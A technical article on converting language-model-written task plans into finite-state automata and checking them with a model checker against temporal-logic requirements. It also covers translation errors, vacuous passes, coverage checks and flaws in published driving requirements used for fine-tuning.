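# Checking language-model-written task automata with a model checker, and using the results to correct and fine-tune the model

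## Automata, requirements and model checkers

A large language model can write out a task, such as crossing a road or turning right at a junction, as a numbered list of steps. Since 2022, researchers have turned such lists into finite-state automata, which are simple enough that a program called a model checker can examine everything they could do. The model checker compares the automaton with formal requirements (for instance, that a car never moves off unless the light is green) and either confirms that every possible run meets them or returns a run that breaks one. An engineer can then put that run into a new prompt and ask for a better plan, or collect verdicts on many plans and use them to fine-tune the language model.

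Engineers have used model checkers on hardware and software for decades. Now a language model can write the automaton and, in some recent work, the requirements too. Most of the terms come from model checking, and a single example, a traffic light, is enough to explain them.

### Propositions, automata and controllers

A proposition is a named statement that is true or false at each moment, such as "pedestrian in front" or "the light is green". The designer of a task chooses a finite set P of propositions, and the automaton's input at each moment is the subset of propositions in P that are true. Three propositions, one for each colour of a traffic light, allow 2³ = 8 subsets, but a working light produces only three of them.

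A finite-state automaton is a machine with finitely many states that moves between them according to what is currently true. Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, write it as a tuple ⟨Σ, A, Q, q₀, δ⟩. Q is the set of states and q₀ the starting state. Σ contains the possible inputs and A the possible outputs. The function δ defines the permitted moves. If δ(q, σ, a, q′) = 1, then in state q, on input σ, the machine may output a and move to state q′. δ may permit several moves for the same state and input. When the outputs are actions, the automaton is a controller, and a robot can run it directly. A includes an empty output for steps in which the controller does nothing.

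Take two controllers for moving off at a traffic light.

- Controller A has the states q1 and done. In q1, if the light is green, it outputs "go" and passes to done; otherwise it outputs nothing and stays in q1.
- Controller B has the states q1, q2 and done. In q1, if the light is green, it passes to q2 without any output; otherwise it stays. In q2 it outputs "go", whatever the light shows, and passes to done.

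In words, A is "if the light is green, go", and B is "1. Wait for the light to turn green. 2. Go." The 2022 paper's algorithm, GLM2FSA, which builds states and moves from the grammar of each step, would turn these into two different machines, though most people would read them as the same instruction.

### The environment model and the product

Whether B is dangerous depends on the light. An environment model is a transition system that describes how the world outside the controller can change. It consists of a set of states, the permitted moves between them, and a label on each state that lists the propositions true there. The model here has three states, one for each colour of the light. The light starts at red, turns green, then yellow, then red again, changing at every step. Real lights hold each colour for longer, but this simplification keeps the runs short enough to write out.

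In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) explain their environment models with a traffic light that changes in the same order, but the transitions they print (green to red, red to yellow, yellow to green) run the cycle backwards. A model checker cannot detect this kind of error, because the environment model is its only information about the world.

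The product automaton combines the two machines into one whose states are pairs (p, q) of an environment state and a controller state. It can move from (p, q) to (p′, q′) if the environment can move from p to p′ and the controller, given the label of p as input, can move from q to q′ with some output a. That step is labelled with both the label of p and a, so it records each action together with the light the controller took it under. In the 2022 definition, the environment's next state may also depend on the action, but the traffic light changes regardless of what the driver does.

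### Requirements in temporal logic

A requirement is a condition on whole runs, usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL adds four operators to the "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" of propositional logic.

| Operator | Other notation | True at a moment if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| G φ ("always") | □φ | φ is true then and at every later moment | G(go → green) |
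| F φ ("eventually") | ◊φ | φ is true then or at some later moment | F go |
| X φ ("next") | ○φ | φ is true at the next moment | X green |
| φ U ψ ("until") | | ψ is true then or later, and φ is true at every moment before that | (¬go) U green |

Two of the four temporal operators are enough, because F and G can be defined using U. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, since φ always holds exactly when ¬φ never does.

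A safety requirement rules out something bad, and a finite run can prove that a system violates it. For example, a single "go" at yellow violates G(go → green), whatever happens afterwards. The driving rules in the 2023 paper include G(¬green traffic light → ¬go straight), which is the same requirement in contrapositive form. A progress requirement, called "liveness" in the literature, is that something good eventually happens, as in F go. No finite run can prove that a system violates F go, because the car might still move off later. Designers need both kinds of requirement, since a controller that never outputs "go" satisfies G(go → green) vacuously, but the car never leaves the junction.

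### The check, by hand

Controller B and the light each have three states, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. From the starting pair (red, q1), the product has only one possible transition.

| Step | Light | State of B | Output | go → green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | q1 | none | true |
| 1 | green | q1 | none | true |
| 2 | yellow | q2 | go | false |
| 3 | red | done | none | true |
| 4 | green | done | none | true |
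| 5 | yellow | done | none | true |

After step 5 the run returns to the pair of step 3 and repeats forever. Six of the nine pairs are therefore reachable; (yellow, q1), (red, q2) and (green, q2) never occur. B fails G(go → green), and the checker returns the run (red, q1), (green, q1), (yellow, q2) as a counterexample, which is a run that violates the requirement. The counterexample also shows that B fails because it acts on a colour it read one step earlier. Controller A has six pairs, five of them reachable, and passes because it outputs "go" only in (green, q1).

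The choice of starting pairs is a convention. In the 2023 paper, the product starts from every environment state. Doing the same here would make (yellow, q1) reachable for B and raise the count to seven, but B would still fail.

Plans written by language models have also had B's fault. GPT-3 wrote steps for crossing a road in which the pedestrian waits for green, looks both ways and crosses once no car is coming. The checker found a run in which the light went back to red while the pedestrian waited for the cars. In the 2023 work, Llama 2's steps for a right turn were to look for cars from the left, then for pedestrians, and then to turn without looking left again.

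The code can also introduce the delay. In the input files that Yang and colleagues print in their 2022 paper, the action belongs to the same step as the light that triggers it. In the files they print in 2023, the current light sets the next action, so a controller written like A behaves like B. Anyone reading a verdict needs to know which convention the file follows.

A model checker does the same search by machine. Both papers use NuSMV, an open-source checker, and Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, describe one of its methods, bounded model checking. For a chosen length k, the checker builds a single logical formula:

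Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬Prop(s₀, …, sₖ)

The first part holds if s₀ is a starting state, the middle parts if every step is a permitted move, and the last if the run breaks the requirement. A solver looks for values that make the whole formula true, and any solution is a counterexample. For B, there is no solution at k = 0 or k = 1, and the solution at k = 2 is the run above. For A, the solver has covered every reachable pair by k = 4 without finding a solution, which proves that A meets the requirement.

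Progress requirements need a different kind of counterexample, an endless run. Suppose the light may stay red for any number of steps. Then A fails F go through the run (red, q1), (red, q1), (red, q1), …. A checker can report such a run as a loop and the steps leading into it, because an endless run through finitely many pairs must repeat some of them. One of the road-crossing plans in the 2022 paper produced the run (p₀, q₁), (p₀, q₂), (p₀, q₃), (p₀, q₃), …, in which the environment never leaves its first state. The environment model required the action "approach pedestrian crossing", but GPT-3's steps omitted it, so the plan never reached its goal.

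### Testing, and asking a language model

A test runs the controller and observes the result. With the simple light, one test exposes B because the product has only one run. If green instead had a 99 percent chance of continuing at each step, B would go one step after the first green and break the rule in one run out of a hundred. A hundred independent tests would then all pass with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the environment model permits green to turn yellow after one step, the model checker follows that branch, however unlikely it is, and reports the violation.

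A model checker covers all runs of the model, but a pass carries over to the real system only if the model includes every change the system can make (a later section discusses how large such a model has to be). Where no model exists, Yang and colleagues instead test the controller by running it in a simulator and counting the share of recorded runs that satisfy each requirement. Size also limits model checking. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that applied it to long, realistic agent tasks, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions.

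Older language models were bad at judging whether a plan is sound, although asking them takes far less work than using a model checker. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 solve number puzzles, graph-colouring problems and planning problems, criticise its own answers and try again. The self-criticism made results worse in almost every domain, largely because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. Results improved substantially when a conventional program checked the answers instead, and most of the gain remained when GPT-4 received no feedback and just tried again until an answer passed.

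Ramani and colleagues found that newer language models judged plans more accurately without a model checker. They tested GPT-5 on plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 99.65 percent. When it translated the plans into NuSMV models and the checker gave the verdict, the score was 96.30 percent, excluding the 6.87 percent of cases that ended without a verdict. GPT-4o also did better without the checker, scoring 79.95 percent against 51.48 percent. On this evidence, a model checker is no more accurate than a good language model at telling valid plans from invalid ones. But each plan was a fixed sequence of actions with only one run, so an exhaustive search had little to explore. A controller in a changing environment has many runs. There, unlike a reviewer who can only give an opinion, the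 checker can prove that the model it received meets the requirement or produce a specific run that violates it.

Either method can go wrong if the translation is bad. Ramani and colleagues report that some of GPT-5's formal models passed although they did not fully reflect the plan's intent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that review by a language model has a further weakness, because a model that writes an unsafe plan may also defend it when asked for a critique.

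### Controllers and reward machines

A task automaton that outputs rewards instead of actions is called a reward machine. Reward machines come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) defines one as an automaton that turns a sequence of labels into a sequence of rewards. In the standard example, from *Reward Machines* by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), a learner must deliver coffee in an office with fragile decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the learner picks up coffee, and in its second state it gives a reward of 1 if the learner reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. The machine defines success but not how the learner should move. Because it is still a finite-state automaton over propositions,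 a model checker can check it in the same way as a controller, for example against the requirement that no reward ever follows a broken decoration. A pass shows that the scoring is right, but not how the learner will behave. Researchers may settle for testing, which is weaker than model checking. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), for example, runs example traces through the machine and looks at whether each ends in the right kind of state.

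### Origin of the approach

In December 2022, Yang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin joined the two fields with GLM2FSA, an algorithm they applied to plans from GPT-3. They described it as, to their knowledge, the first to build automata from a large language model's text and formally verify the knowledge in them for sequential decision-making. They also used counterexamples to revise the prompts. In 2023, the Austin group ranked Llama 2's answers by how many requirements their controllers met and fine-tuned the model on the rankings. The GLM2FSA work first appeared in conference proceedings in May 2025, when Yang, Neary and Topcu (2025) published a version under the same title with an autonomous-driving application.

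Others have since built the check into tools for ordinary users. In *VeriPlan* (2025), the user decides whether the rules for a plan are correct and how strict they should be. A model checker then compares the language model's plan with those rules. Both the user and the language model receive the list of broken rules, and the language model writes a new plan.

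## Turning a language model's answer into an automaton

A model checker takes states and transitions as input, but a language model writes text. Researchers have converted this text into automata in three ways. GLM2FSA applies fixed grammar rules to a numbered list of steps, Exe2FSA converts a robot program, and in some recent studies the language model writes the transition table itself. Any of these conversions can change the plan, so the checker may report a violation that the original plan does not contain (a false alarm) or miss one that it does contain (a missed fault).

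### GLM2FSA: one state per step

Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with "Steps for:", the task and the marker "[1]", so that it continued with a numbered list. When a step was too coarse, they asked for substeps in the same format. They also raised the probability of words such as "if" and "wait", because the rules that follow recognise only a few keywords.

The language-processing library spaCy then tags each word's part of speech. Each verb and its dependent noun form a verb phrase in base form, so "crossing the road" becomes "cross road". A verb phrase counts as an action unless a keyword marks it as a condition. The words "and", "or" and "not" become logical operators. Step i becomes state qᵢ, and the last step is followed by a final state that the machine never leaves.

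The keyword determines the transitions out of qᵢ. In this table, C is a condition and A an action.

| Wording of step i | Transitions from qᵢ |
|---|---|
| A, with no keyword | always: do A, move to qᵢ₊₁ |
| "go to step j" | always: do nothing, move to qⱼ |
| "if C, A" | if C: do A, move to qᵢ₊₁ (or to qⱼ, if A is a jump to step j); if not C: do nothing, stay |
| "if C, A₁; if not C, A₂" | if C: do A₁, move to qⱼ; if not C: do A₂, move to qₖ |
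| "wait for C, then A" or "A after C" | if C: do A, move to qᵢ₊₁; if not C: do nothing, stay |
| "A until C" | if not C: do A, stay; if C: do nothing, move to qᵢ₊₁ |

GLM2FSA gives "if" and "wait" the same transitions, so when an "if" condition is false, the automaton stays in its current state until the condition becomes true. In a programming language, and usually in English, a false condition instead means skipping to the next step.

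GPT-3's plan for crossing at a traffic light, slightly shortened, shows the rules at work:

1. Find the traffic light.
2. Wait for it to turn green.
3. Look both ways before crossing.
4. Cross if no cars are coming.

| State | Condition | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | always | find light | q2 |
| q2 | green | none | q3 |
| q2 | not green | none | q2 |
| q3 | always | look both ways | q4 |
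| q4 | no car coming | cross road | done |
| q4 | car coming | none | q4 |
| done | always | none | done |

The four steps produce an automaton with five states and seven transitions. In state q4, the automaton checks for cars but no longer checks the light, so the pedestrian can cross on red after waiting for a car.

Applied literally, the rules would convert step 3 incorrectly because "before" is not one of the keywords. They would make both "look both ways" and "cross road" actions of q3, so the pedestrian would step out while still looking. A checker would then report a violation that no human reader would find in the plan. In the NuSMV input file that Yang and colleagues print, this step contains only the looking, so either their parser drops such clauses or they edited the result by hand.

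Other unsupported words cause similar problems. One of GPT-3's substeps tells the pedestrian to return to step 2 once the cars have passed. No rule covers "once", and in the printed file this step leads to the crossing unconditionally. A new car can arrive in between, which the text had ruled out. Ignoring a word can also hide a fault in the plan. If a driving plan includes "Stop unless the road looks empty" and "unless" is ignored, the default rule produces an automaton that always stops. This automaton satisfies the requirement to stop at stop signs, although a driver who followed the text could drive past one.

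The "if" rule caused a problem in GPT-3's plan for crossing a road without lights. Step 2 is to cross if no cars are coming, and step 3 is to wait for the cars to pass if some are. A person reads these as alternatives, but the if/else rule covers alternatives only within a single step. Taken literally, the rules have the pedestrian cross in q2 and then stand in q3 until a car appears. If none ever does, the controller never reaches its final state and fails the printed requirement that it should, which is a false alarm. The paper's automaton avoids this by merging the two steps into one state, which is sensible but doesn't follow from the printed rules.

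The same rule can conceal a fault. If the plan is "1. If the light is green, drive up to the line. 2. Turn right.", a driver who arrives at a red light skips step 1 and turns. GLM2FSA's automaton waits in q1 for green, so it meets the requirement that no turn comes before the first green. This verdict is correct for a robot that runs the automaton, since the robot waits too, but it is wrong for the text. That matters in the 2023 fine-tuning work, where the verdict on an automaton determines which text the language model learns to prefer.

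*Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2024) describes LLM2Automata, a later variant that also asks the language model for each action's precondition and effect, which adds conditions that the steps do not mention. The automaton then takes an ordinary step only when its precondition holds. For example, GPT-4 gave "cross road" two preconditions, a green light and being at the crossing. The automaton for the plan "approach the crossing, wait for green, cross" therefore checks the light again at the moment of crossing, whereas GLM2FSA's default rule would let the pedestrian cross after the light had changed back.

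The extra conditions can also block a plan. For "approach pedestrian crossing", GPT-4 gave the precondition that the pedestrian is not yet at the crossing. Under the rule as printed, a pedestrian who starts at the crossing stays in the first step forever. The plan still meets safety requirements, but it fails a requirement to reach the other side.

### Matching the vocabulary

The automaton and the environment model must use the same names. If the plan contains "walk across the road" and the environment model contains "cross the road", NuSMV treats them as two unrelated propositions.

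GLM2FSA queries the language model about whether each pair of phrases leads to the same effect. If the answer is yes, it keeps one phrase and substitutes it for the other everywhere. A dozen phrases require 66 queries. In one example, Yang and colleagues compared GPT-3's steps for restarting a modem and router with instructions from Spectrum, an internet provider. GPT-3 classified disconnecting the router's power source as the same as turning off the router, which is reasonable.

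A wrong "no" produces a false alarm, because the plan contains the required action under another name. The alarm about "approach pedestrian crossing" missing from GPT-3's road-crossing plan is a borderline case. The plan began with finding the traffic light, and the alarm would have disappeared if someone had accepted that as the same step.

A wrong "yes" can hide a fault in a plan. If the language model merges "the cars' light turns green" with "the pedestrians' light turns green", the checker has only one proposition for both lights, so it would pass a plan that sends the pedestrian across on the cars' green.

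In their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues fixed the vocabulary in advance, with ten propositions, such as "car from left" and "pedestrian at right", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight. Llama 2 first wrote its steps freely and then had to rewrite them using this vocabulary.

The rewriting changed the meaning of the paper's main example. Llama 2's plan for a right turn originally ended with turning "if it is safe", but in the rewritten version the vehicle turns if there is no pedestrian on the right. "Safe" would normally also cover a car approaching from the left. The paper presents the resulting counterexample, in which the vehicle turns in front of such a car, as an edge case that a person could hardly catch by inspection. But a careful driver following the original wording would not have turned. The rewriting caused at least part of the fault, so the counterexample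 is weak evidence about the original plan.

The authors acknowledge that this step can introduce mistakes. They fine-tune the model partly to make these mistakes rarer, by training it to write steps that are easy to align with the list. A fixed list also limits what a check can find. This one has no proposition for cyclists, so a plan that gives way to cyclists and a plan that ignores them can become the same automaton.

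Both methods use a language model for part of the checking process, and in these experiments it was the same model that wrote the plan. NuSMV still searches exhaustively, but it searches the language model's interpretation of the plan, which may differ from a person's.

### Exe2FSA: from a program to an automaton

Programs leave less room for interpretation, because an `if` statement has a fixed meaning. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, had GPT-4o-mini write robot programs and converted them into automata with an algorithm called Exe2FSA. The robot's designer supplies sensing functions, such as `pedestrian_observed()`, which return true or false, and action functions, such as `stop()` and `velocity_publisher()`, which make the robot act. The designer also provides a map from function calls to propositions.

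The conversion has three stages:

1. A standard parser turns the program into a syntax tree, in which each keyword or function is a node and the code it governs hangs below it.
2. Exe2FSA walks the tree from the top, visiting each node before its children. When it finds a keyword such as `if` or `while` with nothing but simple elements below it, a component called the keyword processor builds a small automaton from a stored rule. Otherwise the algorithm goes one level deeper.
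3. It joins the small automata in the order of the program.

Actions label the states here, whereas in GLM2FSA they label the transitions. The robot's observation in one state therefore affects its action in the next state, so the requirement uses the "next" operator, X: G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity).

Consider a two-line program:

```
if pedestrian_observed(): stop()
velocity_publisher()
```

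The `if` becomes a state c, which tests for a pedestrian, and a state s, labelled "stop". From c, the machine moves to s if there is a pedestrian and otherwise to a state v, labelled "publish velocity". From s it always moves to v. The program fails the requirement because a pedestrian may still be in front of the robot when it leaves s. If `while` replaces `if`, s leads back to c instead. The machine can then reach v only from c when no pedestrian is there, so the program passes. One of GPT-4o-mini's plans for a right turn had the same fault as the `if` version.

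Yang and colleagues require the automaton's runs to include every sequence of calls that the program can make. This standard is sensible because, for a safety requirement, extra runs can only cause false alarms, while a missing run can hide a fault.

The standard can hold only for code that the rules cover. The keyword processor cannot handle other structures, and the paper does not explain what happens when a program contains one. If the conversion stops with an error, the engineer loses a plan but is not misled. If it skips the unsupported code, any unsafe action in that code will be missing from the automaton, and the check may pass. Skipping code is more serious than dropping a word in GLM2FSA, because here the robot runs the program and not the automaton.

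The pseudocode for joining the pieces also appears to contain an error. It attaches each new piece to the first state of the previous one, through a transition whose condition is always true. If the first state of a `while` loop is the one that tests the condition, the machine can leave the loop with a pedestrian still in front, and the safe program above would fail the check.

Two simplifications carry further risks. The first is that the authors leave variable assignments out of their diagrams as irrelevant to the requirement. That is fine for a speed or a duration, but a variable can also store a sensor reading. A program might save the result of `pedestrian_observed()`, drive ten metres and then act on the saved value. An automaton that represents the saved value as a current reading would not show the fault.

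The automaton also depends on the map from calls to propositions. For the outdoor robot, this map turns every call to `velocity_publisher()` into "publish velocity", whatever the speed or direction. A command to move at zero speed would therefore count as moving and could raise a false alarm. A plan that turns left when the task was to turn right would pass, since no proposition distinguishes left turns from right turns.

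### Asking for the transition table

The most direct method is to have the language model write the automaton. In *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0*, Nguena Timo, Rodriguez and Avellaneda (2026) asked GPT-4o for a table with the columns State, Input, Output and Next_State. The row `S0,a,0,S2` means that in state S0, on input a, the machine outputs 0 and moves to S2. The prompt required the machine to be complete and deterministic, so the table should have exactly one row for each pair of state and input.

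Four experiments measured accuracy on randomly generated machines with five inputs and two outputs. A program described each machine in English, one sentence per transition, and GPT-4o had to turn the description back into a table. Each experiment was paired with a different method of repairing wrong tables.

| Experiment, by repair method | Faulty tables, 5 states | Faulty tables, 10 states |
|---|---|---|
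| List of wrong transitions | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Distinguishing sequences | 1 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Checking sequences | 5 of 30 | not tested |
| Fault models, with a new prompt | 15 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

More of the tables were faulty for larger machines, and the prompt may matter as much as the size. With the new prompt, half of the five-state tables were wrong. GPT-4o correctly transcribed the only 25-state machine tested, but one case is little evidence about machines of that size.

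In the experiment that listed the wrong transitions, the ten-state tables had 33 faults in total, an average of 1.1 each, but all of them were in nine tables, and one table had 11. Missing transitions were the most frequent fault, averaging 0.43 per table, followed by wrong next states (0.33), wrong outputs (0.27) and extra transitions (0.07). Nguena Timo and colleagues, who report these averages, nevertheless describe missing transitions and wrong outputs as the most frequent faults.

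A short script can catch missing and extra rows before any model checking, because the table for a complete machine with ten states and five inputs must have 50 rows, one for each state-input pair. Missing and extra rows made up a little under half of the faults. The script can't detect a wrong output or next state this way, because the table still has one row for each pair.

If a missing row goes unnoticed, a run that reaches the gap cannot continue. LTL requirements apply to infinite runs, so a checker may ignore the blocked run and miss any violation that would have followed. An engineer might instead fill the gap with "do nothing and stay", but the resulting machine could then fail a progress requirement that the machine described in the answer meets. A wrong next state can hide a real violation or create a false one, depending on whether it leads around a dangerous part of the machine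 or into it.

This test was easy in that the description already listed every transition, so GPT-4o only had to transcribe them. But random machines offer no context to help the model detect a mistake, and the authors expect better results on descriptions of real systems.

*Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a broader test, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had to produce whole state machines from a single prompt. Claude's F1 score for identifying states was 0.90, and GPT-4o's was 0.80. For hierarchical states, which contain smaller machines, the scores fell to 0.65 and 0.58. On average, both models had higher precision than recall, so they left parts out more often than they invented them. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

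### Writing the checker's input file

All of these methods still require a person or program to express the automaton in the model checker's own language. The two early papers print their NuSMV files, and both contain discrepancies.

In the 2022 file, Yang and colleagues include a state where a pedestrian at a traffic light waits for green. If the light is red, this state leads to the branch for roads without a light, where the pedestrian crosses as soon as no car is coming. The cause is probably a one-digit typo, state 12 instead of state 22. The file requires the pedestrian to reach the other side without stepping in front of a car. Crossing on red does not violate this requirement, so the check would not reveal the mistake.

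The 2023 file for the right turn differs even more from its automaton. The automaton has five steps and tests for cars from the left, but the module that Yang and colleagues print has no steps and permits a right turn whenever the light is green and no car is coming from the right. The counterexample in the paper passes through controller states q3, q4 and q5, which do not exist in this module, so the authors must have obtained it from a different file.

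## Writing the requirements

A model checker tests a controller against whatever requirements it is given, even if they are incomplete or wrong. A good set of requirements should rule out useless controllers as well as dangerous ones. The driving requirements that Yang and colleagues used in 2023 don't do this reliably, and working through them shows what to look for when writing a set.

### Fifteen driving requirements

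The appendix to the 2023 paper lists 15 requirements. Six of them, in words:

- **Number 3:** if the traffic light is not green, the car does not go straight.
- **Number 4:** if there is a stop sign, the car stops, then or later.
- **Number 5:** if a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right, the car does not turn right.
- **Number 10:** if the traffic light is green, the car does something other than stop, then or later.
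- **Number 12:** if the car turns left without a green left-turn light, no car is coming from the left, the right or the opposite direction.
- **Number 13:** at a stop sign with no car from the left or right, the car does something other than stop, then or later.

A simple way to test a list of requirements is to apply it to controllers that nobody would want. Yang and colleagues report no such test, so the results below come from applying their formulas by hand to two such controllers, one that stops at every step and one that goes straight at every step. "Green" refers to the traffic light and "arrow" to the green left-turn light.

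| No. | Requirement | Always stop | Always go straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G(pedestrian → F stop) | pass | fail |
| 2 | G(opposite car ∧ ¬arrow → ¬turn left) | pass | pass |
| 3 | G(¬green → ¬go straight) | pass | fail |
| 4 | G(stop sign → F stop) | pass | fail |
| 5 | G(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right → ¬turn right) | pass | pass |
| 6 | G(stop ∨ go straight ∨ turn left ∨ turn right) | pass | pass |
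| 7 | F(green ∨ arrow) → F ¬stop | fail | pass |
| 8 | G(¬green → F stop) | pass | fail |
| 9 | G(car from left → ¬(turn left ∨ turn right)) | pass | pass |
| 10 | G(green → F ¬stop) | fail | pass |
| 11 | G(turn right ∧ ¬green → ¬car from left) | pass | pass |
| 12 | G(turn left ∧ ¬arrow → no car from left, right or opposite) | pass | pass |
| 13 | G(stop sign ∧ no car from left or right → F ¬stop) | fail | pass |
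| 14 | G(go straight → ¬pedestrian in front) | pass | fail |
| 15 | G(turn right ∧ stop sign → ¬car from left) | pass | pass |

The controller that always stops passes 12 of the 15 requirements, or 80 percent. It fails only numbers 7, 10 and 13, which require the car to move eventually. The controller that always goes straight drives through red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, and still passes 10, or 67 percent. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the share of requirements that Llama 2's controllers passed from 60 to 90 percent. Both useless controllers therefore beat the untuned model, so the percentage alone cannot show whether a plan is good. The fine-tuned controllers in the paper do turn, so this doesn't mean that Llama 2 learned to stand still.

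The table assumes an environment with both traffic lights and stop signs, like the combined model that Yang and colleagues built from separate scenes. In a single scene, the stationary car scores even higher if propositions for missing objects count as false.

| Scene | Requirements failed | Requirements passed |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light and stop sign | 7, 10, 13 | 12 (80%) |
| Traffic light only | 7, 10 | 13 (87%) |
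| Stop sign only | 13 | 14 (93%) |
| Roundabout or wide median, with neither | none | 15 (100%) |

Number 3 causes the opposite problem in scenes without a light. "Not green" is always true there, so the car is never allowed to go straight. A sensible controller that stops at the sign, waits for a gap and then drives straight on will fail number 3, and can at best tie with the car that never moves. The requirement should apply only where there is a light.

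Counting the requirements met also gives some faults more weight than others. Turning right in front of a car from the left breaks requirements 5 and 9, plus 11 if the light is not green and 15 if there is a stop sign. Driving straight at a pedestrian breaks only requirement 14. Requirement 12 already covers requirement 2. Requirement 6 always holds in the NuSMV files that Yang and colleagues print, because the action variable always has one of the four listed values.

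Numbers 1, 4 and 8 are also weak because they allow the stop to happen at any later time. A car that ignores a stop sign passes number 4 if it stops at some later junction. G(stop sign → stop) would be too strict, because the car could never leave while the sign is in view. The requirement should apply only at the step when a sign comes into view: G(¬stop sign ∧ X stop sign → X stop). A run that starts at a sign needs a separate condition for its first step.

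### Vacuous passes

At the roundabout, the stationary car satisfies requirement 10 only because no light ever turns green. The checker's output is the same for this vacuous pass as for a genuine one. Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003), in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, point out that most model checkers return a counterexample for a failure but no evidence for a pass.

An engineer can detect a vacuous pass by running a second check with an altered requirement. For requirement 10, the engineer replaces the right-hand side with "false", which gives G(green → false), equivalent to G ¬green. If this also passes, the light is never green and the first pass was vacuous.

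Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) defines vacuity more broadly, counting a pass as vacuous if some part of the formula has no effect on the verdict. By this definition, all 12 of the stationary car's passes are vacuous, so its score would be zero if only non-vacuous passes counted. In number 3, for example, replacing "not green" with "true" gives G ¬go straight, which the car also passes, so the light made no difference.

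Good controllers also pass some requirements vacuously. At a junction with a light but no stop sign, a controller that only stops or turns right passes at least seven requirements vacuously: 2 and 12 because it never turns left, 3 and 14 because it never goes straight, and 4, 13 and 15 because there is no sign. None of these passes is a fault. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that, according to earlier studies, engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem, and that some detection methods take a long time to produce results engineers don't need.

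Basic vacuity checking requires a manageable amount of computation. *LASA* (2025), which applies vacuity checks to hardware security properties written by a language model, gives an upper bound equal to the computation for an ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now run vacuity checks as a standard step. It adds that no equivalent exists for the hand-written tests used to decide whether an AI agent has finished a job, although those tests can also pass vacuously.

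### Coverage and mutation

Even if every pass is genuine, the requirements may omit a dangerous fault. Coverage checks test for such gaps by altering the controller and running the model checker again. If an altered version, or mutant, still satisfies every requirement, the requirements do not constrain the part that changed.

In *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi describe two kinds of alteration. One flips a signal in a single state, and the other fixes a signal to true or false in every state. Both apply only to signals that the system controls. Altering the colour of the traffic light makes no sense, because the controller has to work for every colour.

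Controller A from the traffic-light example, which outputs "go" once when the light is green, has five reachable pairs. Flipping its output in one pair at a time gives five mutants.

| Light and state | Altered output | G(go → green) | F go |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, q1 | go | fail | pass |
| green, q1 | none | pass | fail |
| yellow, done | go | fail | pass |
| red, done | go | fail | pass |
| green, done | go | pass | pass |

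The safety requirement alone detects three mutants. It misses the mutant that never moves off, which fails only when the engineer adds the requirement F go. The last mutant outputs "go" again at every later green light and passes both requirements. Whether that matters depends on the task, so a person has to decide whether to add another requirement.

Chockler and colleagues also observe that an empty system can satisfy requirements that apply to all runs, so anyone who wants a system to do something has to write a requirement for it. In the 2024 robot-program paper by Yang and colleagues, each of the seven requirements for three robots forbids an action in some situation, such as moving after seeing a pedestrian or signalling without a target, so a program that loops forever without making the robot act satisfies all seven.

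The 2023 driving requirements also have gaps, and fine-tuning produced a plan that reveals one. Llama 2's original plan for a left turn was to wait for the left-turn light and then for oncoming traffic to clear. The fine-tuned plan turns as soon as the left-turn light is green. The original plan failed requirement 12. The new plan passed all 15 because requirements 2 and 12 mention oncoming cars only when the left-turn light is not green. Oncoming drivers should have a red light at that point, but a careful driver would still check for oncoming cars.

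Comparing the requirements with the vocabulary reveals another gap without model checking. Two of the ten propositions in the 2023 paper, "pedestrian at left" and "flashing left-turn light", appear in none of the 15 formulas. Formula 1 mentions "pedestrian", which presumably includes one on the left, but it requires only that the car stop at some later time. A car can therefore turn left on a green left-turn light, hit a pedestrian, stop at the next red light and still pass the check.

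Engineers have been slower to adopt coverage checks than vacuity checks. *Attention-based Coverage Metrics* describes their use in industrial model checkers as still very partial, and *Static coverage in deductive software verification* says that most techniques for finding faulty software specifications check only for vacuous proofs.

### A requirement with one negation too many

People also write requirements that are simply wrong. In 2024, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini using three driving requirements. Two forbid moving in the step after the robot sees a pedestrian or a car. The paper prints the other as:

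G(¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop sign) → X ¬stop)

The left-hand side expands in two steps:

1. "Not (A or B or C)" means "not A and not B and not C", which gives ¬pedestrian ∧ ¬car ∧ ¬¬stop sign.
2. The double negation cancels, which leaves ¬pedestrian ∧ ¬car ∧ stop sign.

The requirement therefore forbids the robot to stop when there is a stop sign and the way is clear. Without the inner negation, it would forbid the robot to stop when there is no pedestrian, car or stop sign, which is a sensible rule against pointless stopping and probably the intended one.

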